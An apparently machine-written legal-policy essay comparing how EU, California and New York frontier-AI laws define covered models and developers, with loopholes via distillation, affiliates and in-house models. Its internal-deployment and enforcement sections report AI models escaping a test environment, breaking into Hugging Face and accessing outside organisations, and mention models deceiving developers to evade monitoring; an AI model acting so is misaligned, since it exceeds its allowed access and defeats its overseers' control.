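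In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The tenfold saving is an upper estimate based partly on how much smaller some students are than their teachers, and a model's size is not the same as its training compute. In one experiment that measured compute, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less, a 2.5-fold saving. A threshold ten times lower would therefore be too strict for many distilled models. A threshold based on the teacher's compute would avoid estimating savings, but the student's developer may not know that figure if the teacher belongs to another company.

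A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens:

- Training the teacher takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Having the teacher write 1 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Training a student with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

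Recital 111 clearly includes the last two, which come to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. Training the teacher took about 35 times as much. The Commission could argue that all of the teacher's training compute counts because the developer trained the teacher to improve the student. That argument is harder to make if the teacher has other uses.

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. The EU's cumulative total would probably include both stages of training, so it would leave out only the compute that expansion saved. Treating that saving as a loophole is questionable because better data and better algorithms also save compute. A law that adjusted its count separately for every efficient method would need constant revision.

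A developer can also have a finished model work longer on each request, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. According to the estimates in the table, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used a thousand times the normal inference compute. For mathematics and coding, developers could cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but they would need 100,000 to a million times more inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the cost of answering each request might discourage developers from doing this.

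That expectation is outdated, because leading models now routinely reason at length before they answer. When the paper was written, OpenAI had only just released o1, which works this way, and the paper mentions in a footnote that such models might make the technique more important. The paper's estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training is also outdated, because reinforcement learning has grown. The 15% figure is also in doubt, because it comes from a formula for pre-training, which may not predict how much reinforcement learning improves a model.

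The distillation estimates draw on models from 2023 and earlier, including compressed versions of Google's BERT, a language model from 2018. The paper's count of about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26 is from December 2024 and is also outdated. The techniques still work as the paper describes, but its conversion rates are too old and too rough to write into a law.

### Counting the whole project

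*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes avoiding conversion rates by counting everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned training runs, data preparation and the training of any teacher model. Its example is DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3 but did not include the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. DeepSeek also built R1 on V3's base model, so the true cost of V3 alone is uncertain.

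Casper and colleagues would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer could stay under a compute threshold alone by paying people to write training data, or under a cost threshold alone by having a model generate it. Developers would also have to file an itemised report that others could audit. Developers could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering abusive images from the training data, because counting it would discourage safety work. They would have to justify each exemption, since they could present ordinary product work as safety work.

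Their definition of a developer helps cover projects divided between firms, because it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership. If A and B had agreed to develop the model together, their combined compute would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and no one would have to decide which firm acted for the other. An informal understanding might fall outside this definition, but firms seldom hand over a valuable model without a contract.

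If B bought A's model, the proposal would apparently also count A's compute, since it includes what a developer purchases. If B downloaded the model for free, B would count only its own 2 × 10^24. The proposal makes this exemption because the records behind open models are often incomplete and anyone can already use the models. This is sensible when the two developers are unconnected, but a single developer could abuse the exemption by publishing a half-trained model, finishing it later and counting only the second stage.

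Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer should still count anything it released itself in the six months or so before the new project began. The developer could avoid this by waiting seven months, much as a buyer can space out purchases of assets to escape the 180-day rule in American merger law. But waiting would hurt an AI developer more than a buyer, because the developer's competitors would have the half-trained model in the meantime.

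### Products built on other firms' models

Developers often build on each other's models. Pistillo and Villalobos note that Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on outputs from its R1 model. The largest started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens using roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek trained it further on about 800,000 examples, which would have taken far less than a third of that compute.

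Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Ultra, also from 2025, began as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Nvidia made the model smaller and trained it further. For this, Nvidia used only a small fraction of the roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP needed to meet the one-third criterion, an amount that itself exceeds the EU threshold.

These products are not evidence of avoidance, because companies distil models to make them cheaper to run and start from open models because pre-training is expensive. By contrast, the slower links on Nvidia's A800 chip had no obvious purpose except to meet the export limits. An AI developer can usually say truthfully that it would have distilled its model even without the AI Act. A rule that required proof of intent to avoid the law would therefore rarely apply, so the Commission has to rely on which compute it counts and whom it holds responsible.

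Developers of open-source models have an extra reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP, because the Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission already faces the question of whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released, such as a private teacher model. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), but these enforcement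 powers still took effect in August.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

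On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

The companies' best defence is the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

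The Commission's statements about testing are hard to reconcile. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties apply from the start of the main pre-training run until the model's retirement, including during testing (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market.

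The first view works well enough for a model that its developer later releases, because the Commission can then ask how the provider managed the risks during training. Scannell's reading fits the text better for a model that never leaves the company, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Breaking into another company's computers does not count as supplying that company with a model.

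The Commission has a stronger argument in its own guidelines, which treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others. Andrš similarly argues that companies cannot assume the Act excludes models they keep in-house. A teacher model that generates the training data for a commercial student model could plausibly meet the guidelines' description. That description is harder to apply to a research model that a company is only testing.

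Few research projects use anything near 10^25 FLOP, so a narrow research exemption would burden few of them. A broad exemption would let a developer keep its most capable model private indefinitely, without the systemic-risk duties, while selling smaller models trained on that model's outputs.

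## Large frontier developers in California and New York law

California and New York regulate whoever trains a very large model, so their laws can apply even if the developer never sells it. This avoids the EU's difficulty with models that stay inside the company. The main difficulties with the two state laws are determining who counts as having trained a model and whose revenue counts.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

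### The definitions in SB 53

The main definitions in the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count covers the first training run as well as later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and any other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.
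- A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power to train it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.
- An affiliate is a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.
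- To deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count.

The words "initiated" and "intends" mean that a developer falls under the law when it starts a large enough training run, and it can't avoid the law by stopping partway and calling the half-trained model a separate product. Unlike the EU's recital, the rule for counting compute doesn't mention synthetic data.

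SB 53 combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates to determine whether it is a large frontier developer, but the law has no provision for combining their computing power.

### What each class must do

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
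| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from in-house use | No | Yes |
| File an ownership statement and help pay for the regulator (New York only) | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties for breaches | No | Yes |

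The basic transparency report needs little more than the contents of a product page, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The framework must go further and explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

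As the last row shows, the revenue test determines which frontier developers can be fined. Under the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), only a large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York's penalty clause is also limited to large frontier developers. A company that trains above 10^26 operations with revenue of $400 million therefore has legal duties in both states but faces no fine under either law for ignoring them.

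### How New York changed its test

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The rewrite replaced this spending threshold with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

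A rough calculation shows who benefited. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its rated speed performs some 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so almost anyone who trained a model above that threshold would also have passed the old $100 million test. Under the new test, developers that spend that much but earn less than $500 million have only the lighter duties. However, the old test would eventually have missed some of these developers too, as falling chip prices brought the cost of such a run below $100 million.

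New York also requires a disclosure statement that California does not. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement must name only owners of at least 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed.

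The statement would be a good way to find hidden affiliates, since it asks about any "interest" and so should include non-voting shares. But only large frontier developers have to file it. A laboratory with low revenue becomes large only if a rich investor is its affiliate, and if it believes the investor is not, it files nothing. The office would then have to learn about the investor some other way before it could ask for the document that names the investor. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, about $365,000 a year. (The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, so a defendant's lawyers would have something to work with.)

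### Why the legislators chose revenue

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Newsom objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose advice on thresholds appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

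The experts recommended choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. They thought a revenue or headcount test might be appropriate for a law meant to encourage start-ups. But they called generic tests of company size "generally undesirable" for AI, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and a size test can cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They also advised against using training compute alone, preferring it as an inexpensive first filter.

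SB 53 follows that last piece of advice by applying the revenue test only to developers that meet the compute test. A bank with $10 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Combining the tests largely answers the objection about companies in other industries, but not the one about small companies with risky models.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for members shortly before the final vote, says the two classes put stricter duties on companies that can better afford them. It also lists the increase in the revenue threshold, from $100 million to $500 million, among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill and defended the exemption, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

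The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. The principle is sound, but SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's V3 even without a revenue test. V3 has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's compute threshold.

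*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay that opposed parts of the bill, makes the logical objection more sharply: a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. The essay still grants a practical case for the exemption. Compliance costs money, and a law that only the largest companies could afford to follow would protect them from new competitors.

That defence is less persuasive for some duties than for others, such as writing a safety framework, which a company that can spend $140 million on one training run can afford to do. A better argument is that the exemption spares a young company from penalties and repeated reporting while it is still finding customers, but SB 53 also exempts a company that has billions of dollars and does not want customers.

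### Revenue comes after spending

The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in revenue in 2026 trains a model using more than 10^26 operations in early 2027, releases it that spring and earns $2 billion by December. The laboratory doesn't become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. Before then, it could release that model, and perhaps a second, without publishing a framework.

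A company also has some choice over how much revenue it records. If customers pay $800 million for a laboratory's model through a cloud company that keeps 40%, the laboratory might record all $800 million as its own revenue or only its $480 million share, depending on the contract and the accounting rules. SB 53 uses the term "gross revenues" but doesn't define it. A contract that makes the cloud company the seller could therefore keep the laboratory below the law's revenue threshold, much as a low earnout estimate can keep a merger below the filing threshold.

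Elon Musk's xAI shows how the affiliate clause can make a developer with low revenue of its own qualify as large. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month and expected only about $500 million in revenue that year. But xAI had merged in March with the social network X, whose revenue was in the billions. X's revenue would have counted even without the merger, because Musk controlled both companies.

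Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025. The company has not said publicly whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. If it trained one without revenue or a controlling investor, it would have only the lighter duties. Its founders announced the plan to delay sales more than a year before SB 53 became law, so the plan is not evidence that they structured the company to avoid the law's definitions.

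### Four invented structures

The next table applies the definitions to four hypothetical arrangements. "Clear" means the text settles the question, "arguable" means it favours one answer, and "open" means it gives real support to two answers.

| Arrangement | Question | Answer | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with $40 million in revenue trains above 10^26 operations, using compute and a 49% non-voting investment from a giant | Is the giant an affiliate? | Probably not | Arguable |
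| The giant licenses the finished model and hires the team | Who is the developer? | The laboratory | Clear |
| Firm A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and firm B continues with 5 × 10^25 | Does B count A's compute? | Two readings | Open |
| A developer uses its model only in-house | Does the law apply? | Yes, but with fewer duties | Clear, except for what counts as extensive use |

### The laboratory and its investor

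The laboratory is clearly a frontier developer, but its own revenue is far below $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer only if the giant controls it. Neither state's law defines control.

A court would probably look at other laws to interpret "control". American securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same words as SB 53, and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, contracts or otherwise. California's consumer privacy law lists three forms of control: more than half of any class of voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or the power to exercise a controlling influence over management.

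A non-voting stake doesn't meet any of these definitions by itself, whether it is 49% or 60%. The compute contract is a better argument for control. If it let the investor decide which models the laboratory trains or who may buy them, the investor might have the power to direct the laboratory's policy. Influence over policy isn't enough. The British authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not determine its policy, so an ordinary cloud partnership probably wouldn't amount to control.

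A state could also argue that the giant is itself a developer. If the giant ordered the model and supplied the chips, it may have "initiated the training" and used the computing power. That argument would fail against a passive investor that only rents out its data centres.

### The licensed model and the hired team

The laboratory is the developer because it trained the model. Its engineers did that work as its employees, so they don't take its legal status with them when they leave. A large company that has never trained a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer by licensing one, even if it earns billions and sells the model to millions of people. *More on SB 53* points out that any company with more than $500 million in revenue can avoid becoming a large frontier developer by licensing a base model and customising it. The essay predicts that most large companies will do so anyway,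 because it is cheaper than training a model.

A giant that has already trained its own frontier model, such as Google, would probably have to publish a transparency report on a licensed frontier model before offering it to customers. A frontier developer must publish such a report before deploying "a new frontier model", and the text doesn't limit this to models the developer trained itself.

The licence fee can place the heavier duties on the remainder company instead of the licensee. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection $620 million for its licence. If a remainder company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations recorded such a fee as revenue, it would become a large frontier developer the following January. It would then have to maintain a safety framework after the people who understood the model had left, while a licensee with no frontier model of its own would have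 no duties.

Under the first version of New York's law, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient took over the developer's legal responsibilities. The 2026 rewrite dropped this provision, which would not have covered a non-exclusive licence anyway, since the laboratory keeps its rights.

### Two firms and one model

The finished model took 8 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so it appears to be a frontier model. Firm A never passed the threshold, and whether firm B did depends on how two clauses of SB 53 interact.

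On the narrow reading, B counts only the computing power it used itself, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much "the person has used". B used 5 × 10^25 operations, so the frontier model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it. *More on SB 53* reads the bill this way and concludes that companies that modify someone else's model have no obligations.

A reader's comment under the essay gives the broad reading. The compute count includes "the original training run" as well as later changes to "a preceding foundation model", and the clause doesn't explicitly require the developer to have made that model. On this reading, B counts all 1.3 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier developer.

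Both readings have awkward results. Under the narrow one, two firms can build a model of any size without either becoming a frontier developer, if neither uses more than 10^26 operations. The broad one could make a hospital a frontier developer for briefly fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model, and a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeds $500 million. The word "material" might exclude very small changes, but SB 53 gives no figure. Under the EU's one-third criterion, B would be a provider because its work is 62.5% of A's, but the hospital would not.

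The trade groups asked for clearer rules on companies that modify other firms' models, but did not get them. They were concerned that the original developer might be responsible for another company's modifications.

New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so if A and B had planned the split, they could together count as one developer that used 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The regulator would need evidence of a common plan, and an ordinary sale of a finished model would probably not be enough. The definitions in California's SB 53 include nothing similar. If one parent company owned both A and B, California would add up their revenues but would have to argue that the parent itself had trained the model through its subsidiaries.

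### The model that stays in-house

A developer that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house is still a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report because it has not made the model available to a third party. If it is large, its framework must still cover the risks of in-house use, including the risk that the model will get around human oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator's agreement.

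Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare four regulatory frameworks, including the EU's, and consider California's and New York's rules on internal use the most explicit. Both laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper find that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it, or how much of the company's work depends on it. A model can also move from an experiment to everyday use so gradually that nobody makes the decision that is supposed to prompt the review.

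"Third party" has no definition either. A laboratory that gives a model to a sister company could argue that the model is still in-house. This argument is plausible if the sister company only writes software for the corporate group, but less so if it sells a service that runs on the model.

A developer can also combine in-house use with distillation. Suppose it trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private, and releases a student trained on the teacher's outputs with 10^25 operations. The developer publishes no transparency report on either model, because the teacher is not deployed and the student, if only its own training counts, is not a frontier model. New York's first version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At the prices used above, this student would have cost about $14 million, so that version would have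 covered it. The rewrite dropped that clause to match California's definitions.

Regulators will have trouble checking what they receive. Kwon and Casper point out that the laws require summaries, not the underlying test results, and that neither provides for independent verification. A start-up that has little revenue and keeps its model in-house does not even have to send a summary. New York's list will identify the large developers but not the models they use internally, and California has no such list. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can examine them. The paper also describes an encouraging precedent, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

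### Enforcement so far

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread wording the company itself called "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

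OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the hack and that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called this omission a mistake. Most of the definition's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and a break-in that only exposes data causes none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

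In September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

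OpenAI is a large frontier developer on any reading of the definitions, so none of these disputes is about who qualifies. None involves a company that moved compute, revenue or ownership to escape the definitions either. That is weak evidence that nobody has done so, since a small developer in California doesn't have to tell the state why it thinks it is exempt. But the incentive to restructure is modest, because the heavier duties mostly require publishing documents that the leading developers were already writing, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of training.

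Both states can revisit the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who counts as a covered developer, but the final law only requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's new office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act. It could probably use that power to define control or extensive use, but changing the $500 million figure would take a new law.

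## The proposal to regulate large AI companies instead of models

California and New York consider a company's revenue only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should instead apply to any firm that spends enough on AI research, whatever models it has trained. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

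### The case against model properties

Part of the argument is that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A legislature could respond by basing the law on a better property, such as evidence that a model deceives its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a law applied only to models with a known dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for it, even though the public relies on them to do so. Such properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers disagree about how to measure them. One of the main purposes of a frontier AI law is to find out how dangerous these systems are, so it makes little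 sense to require an answer before the law can apply.

Some risks don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Suppose a company's best model is a capable autonomous agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, but a weaker model from the same company does contain some. If the law required regulators to examine only the stronger model, they would miss the risk of someone using the two together.

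Automated research is another problem for model-based triggers. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. A legislature could cover the new model because it descends from a covered one, but it would then have to decide how much the model and the engineers each contributed to the discovery. A company-based trigger avoids this question because it covers the developer either way. It also avoids the difficulties that private teacher models and the students trained on their outputs cause in both European and Californian law.

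Companies also change more slowly than their products. American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs one by one, since a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a legislator with no technical training can follow how much those firms spend.

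They concede that their approach could cover too little. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, regulating the biggest spenders would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. They also accept that a law could combine the two kinds of trigger.

### A trigger based on spending

The proposal's sample wording covers "an individual or entity that has spent more than $1 billion" on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research is, roughly, work intended to develop general-purpose models that can reason at about a human level or better. The wording is an illustration, and under the proposal a legislature could choose another figure or count only spending on compute.

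Including planned spending avoids the delay in California's test, which is based only on the previous year's revenue. A spending test also covers labs that have raised a lot of money but sell nothing, which a revenue test misses.

The proposal also works well for licence-and-hire deals. When Inflection's engineers moved to Microsoft, their salaries and the chips they used became Microsoft's expenses. A buyer that takes over a research team generally takes over the cost of its research, whether or not the deal counts as a purchase under merger law. SB 53, by contrast, does not apply to a company that only licenses a frontier model.

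### Three sister companies

Suppose one parent owns three companies, and each spends $400 million a year on covered research:

3 × $400 million = $1.2 billion

The group is above the threshold, but none of the three companies is, and the sample wording has no rule for adding their spending together. A regulator could argue that the parent is an entity that spent $1.2 billion. That argument is reasonable if the parent pays the bills, but weaker if each company borrows its own money or covers its costs from its own sales.

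A group could also have one company own the data centres and rent them cheaply to another that trains the models. Most of the cost of training would then appear in the accounts of the first company, which could describe its business as property and electricity.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the basic objection that developers could create several entities and "parcel out R&D expenses among them" to avoid regulation. They reply that other areas of law have developed ways to deal with such manoeuvres, and that an attempt made in bad faith would be particularly obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

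The reply is strongest for the largest developers. At its reported mid-2025 spending rate of about $1 billion a month, xAI would have needed a dozen companies to keep each at or below $1 billion a year, and those companies would still have had to work together on the same models. Splitting is more practical for a developer that spends $1.2 billion a year than for one that spends $12 billion. The paper also refers to closely related groups of entities, so the proposal is plainly meant to cover them. But a court applies the words of a statute, so the reply depends on what existing doctrines can add to those words.

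### What the four doctrines require

The paper names four legal doctrines with quite different purposes: veil piercing, substantive consolidation, the integrated enterprise test and the common control tests of banking law.

**Veil piercing** is an exception to the rule that a company's owners don't have to pay its debts. The test varies by state, but a claimant usually has to prove that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independence, and used that power to commit a fraud or a similar wrong. Some courts demand clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

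*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which the paper cites, shows how hard this can be. A New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and the cabs carried only the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of them sued the owner personally. New York's highest court held that deliberately dividing the fleet was not enough for the claim to proceed, though it accepted that in a suitable case a court could make the larger group of companies pay. An AI developer that divided its spending would have a similar defence. If the statute applies only above $1 billion per entity, spending $400 million in each of three entities isn't obviously wrongful.

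**Substantive consolidation** lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of separate companies. In *In re Owens Corning* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the party seeking consolidation must prove either that the companies ignored their separateness before the bankruptcy so much that creditors relied on dealing with a single business, or that their affairs are now so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. The court refused to consolidate the companies in that case. The doctrine is a way to divide money among creditors, so a safety regulator could hardly use it against a solvent developer.

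The **integrated enterprise test** is much closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan need. American labour law uses it to treat several companies as one employer. The factors are shared operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership. No single factor is decisive, and whoever wants the companies treated as one has to prove it.

The Supreme Court faced almost exactly the sister-company problem in the case the paper cites, *Radio Union v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), where it applied the test to a numerical threshold. The federal labour board dealt only with radio stations that took in at least $100,000 a year. One Alabama station took in less, but it belonged to a group of stations that together took in more, and the Court added up the whole group's revenue.

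Some later courts have been less willing to combine affiliated companies. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeals court in Chicago considered whether small companies, exempt from discrimination laws because they had too few employees, should be counted together with their affiliates. It rejected the four-factor test for that purpose and said it would combine companies only in limited situations, such as when a business had split itself up expressly to avoid the law. Showing that a business did so again requires proof of motive.

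The **banking tests** come from the Bank Holding Company Act, under which a company controls another if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that a company has a "controlling influence" over another's management or policies. The Fed's rules presume such influence in certain situations, including when an investor holds a third or more of the total equity, whether or not its shares carry votes. The investor then has to rebut the presumption.

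| Doctrine | Sister companies | Independent partner or licensee | Minority investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Only with domination and, usually, a wrong | No | Only if it dominates the company |
| Substantive consolidation | Only in bankruptcy | No | No |
| Integrated enterprise | Yes, if they are run together | Rarely, since they have separate owners and managers | Rarely |
| Banking control | Yes | Only if a contract gives it a controlling influence | Yes, at 25% of votes or, by presumption, a third of equity |

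Banking law would treat some AI partnerships differently than merger law does. Under the Fed's approach, Meta would have to show that its 49% stake in Scale AI did not give it control, even if the shares carry no votes. Google's reported 14% stake in Anthropic would not be enough by itself to require Google to show the same.

None of this applies to AI developers automatically. Congress wrote the banking definition for banks, so an AI law would have to copy it to apply it to developers. A court might use the integrated enterprise test to interpret an undefined word like "entity", but the developer would have a good argument that a court should not add affiliates' figures where the law doesn't mention them, because legislatures can include them explicitly, as California did.

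### What the merger cases suggest

Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Nvidia's with Groq apparently escaped ordinary review in the United States. Officials knew about both deals, which were publicly announced, but lacked a legal definition that clearly covered them.

The visibility of large AI companies helps a regulator if the law lets the regulator act. In Britain, the word "enterprise" was broad enough to cover the Inflection team, so this visibility led to a review.

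Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply also concerns bad faith. The merger cases seldom show bad faith clearly, because the buyers had plausible commercial reasons for the deal structures they chose. A developer could likewise have tax, financing or liability reasons for keeping its data centres in a separate company, so the purpose of the arrangement would still be in dispute even if its structure were obvious.

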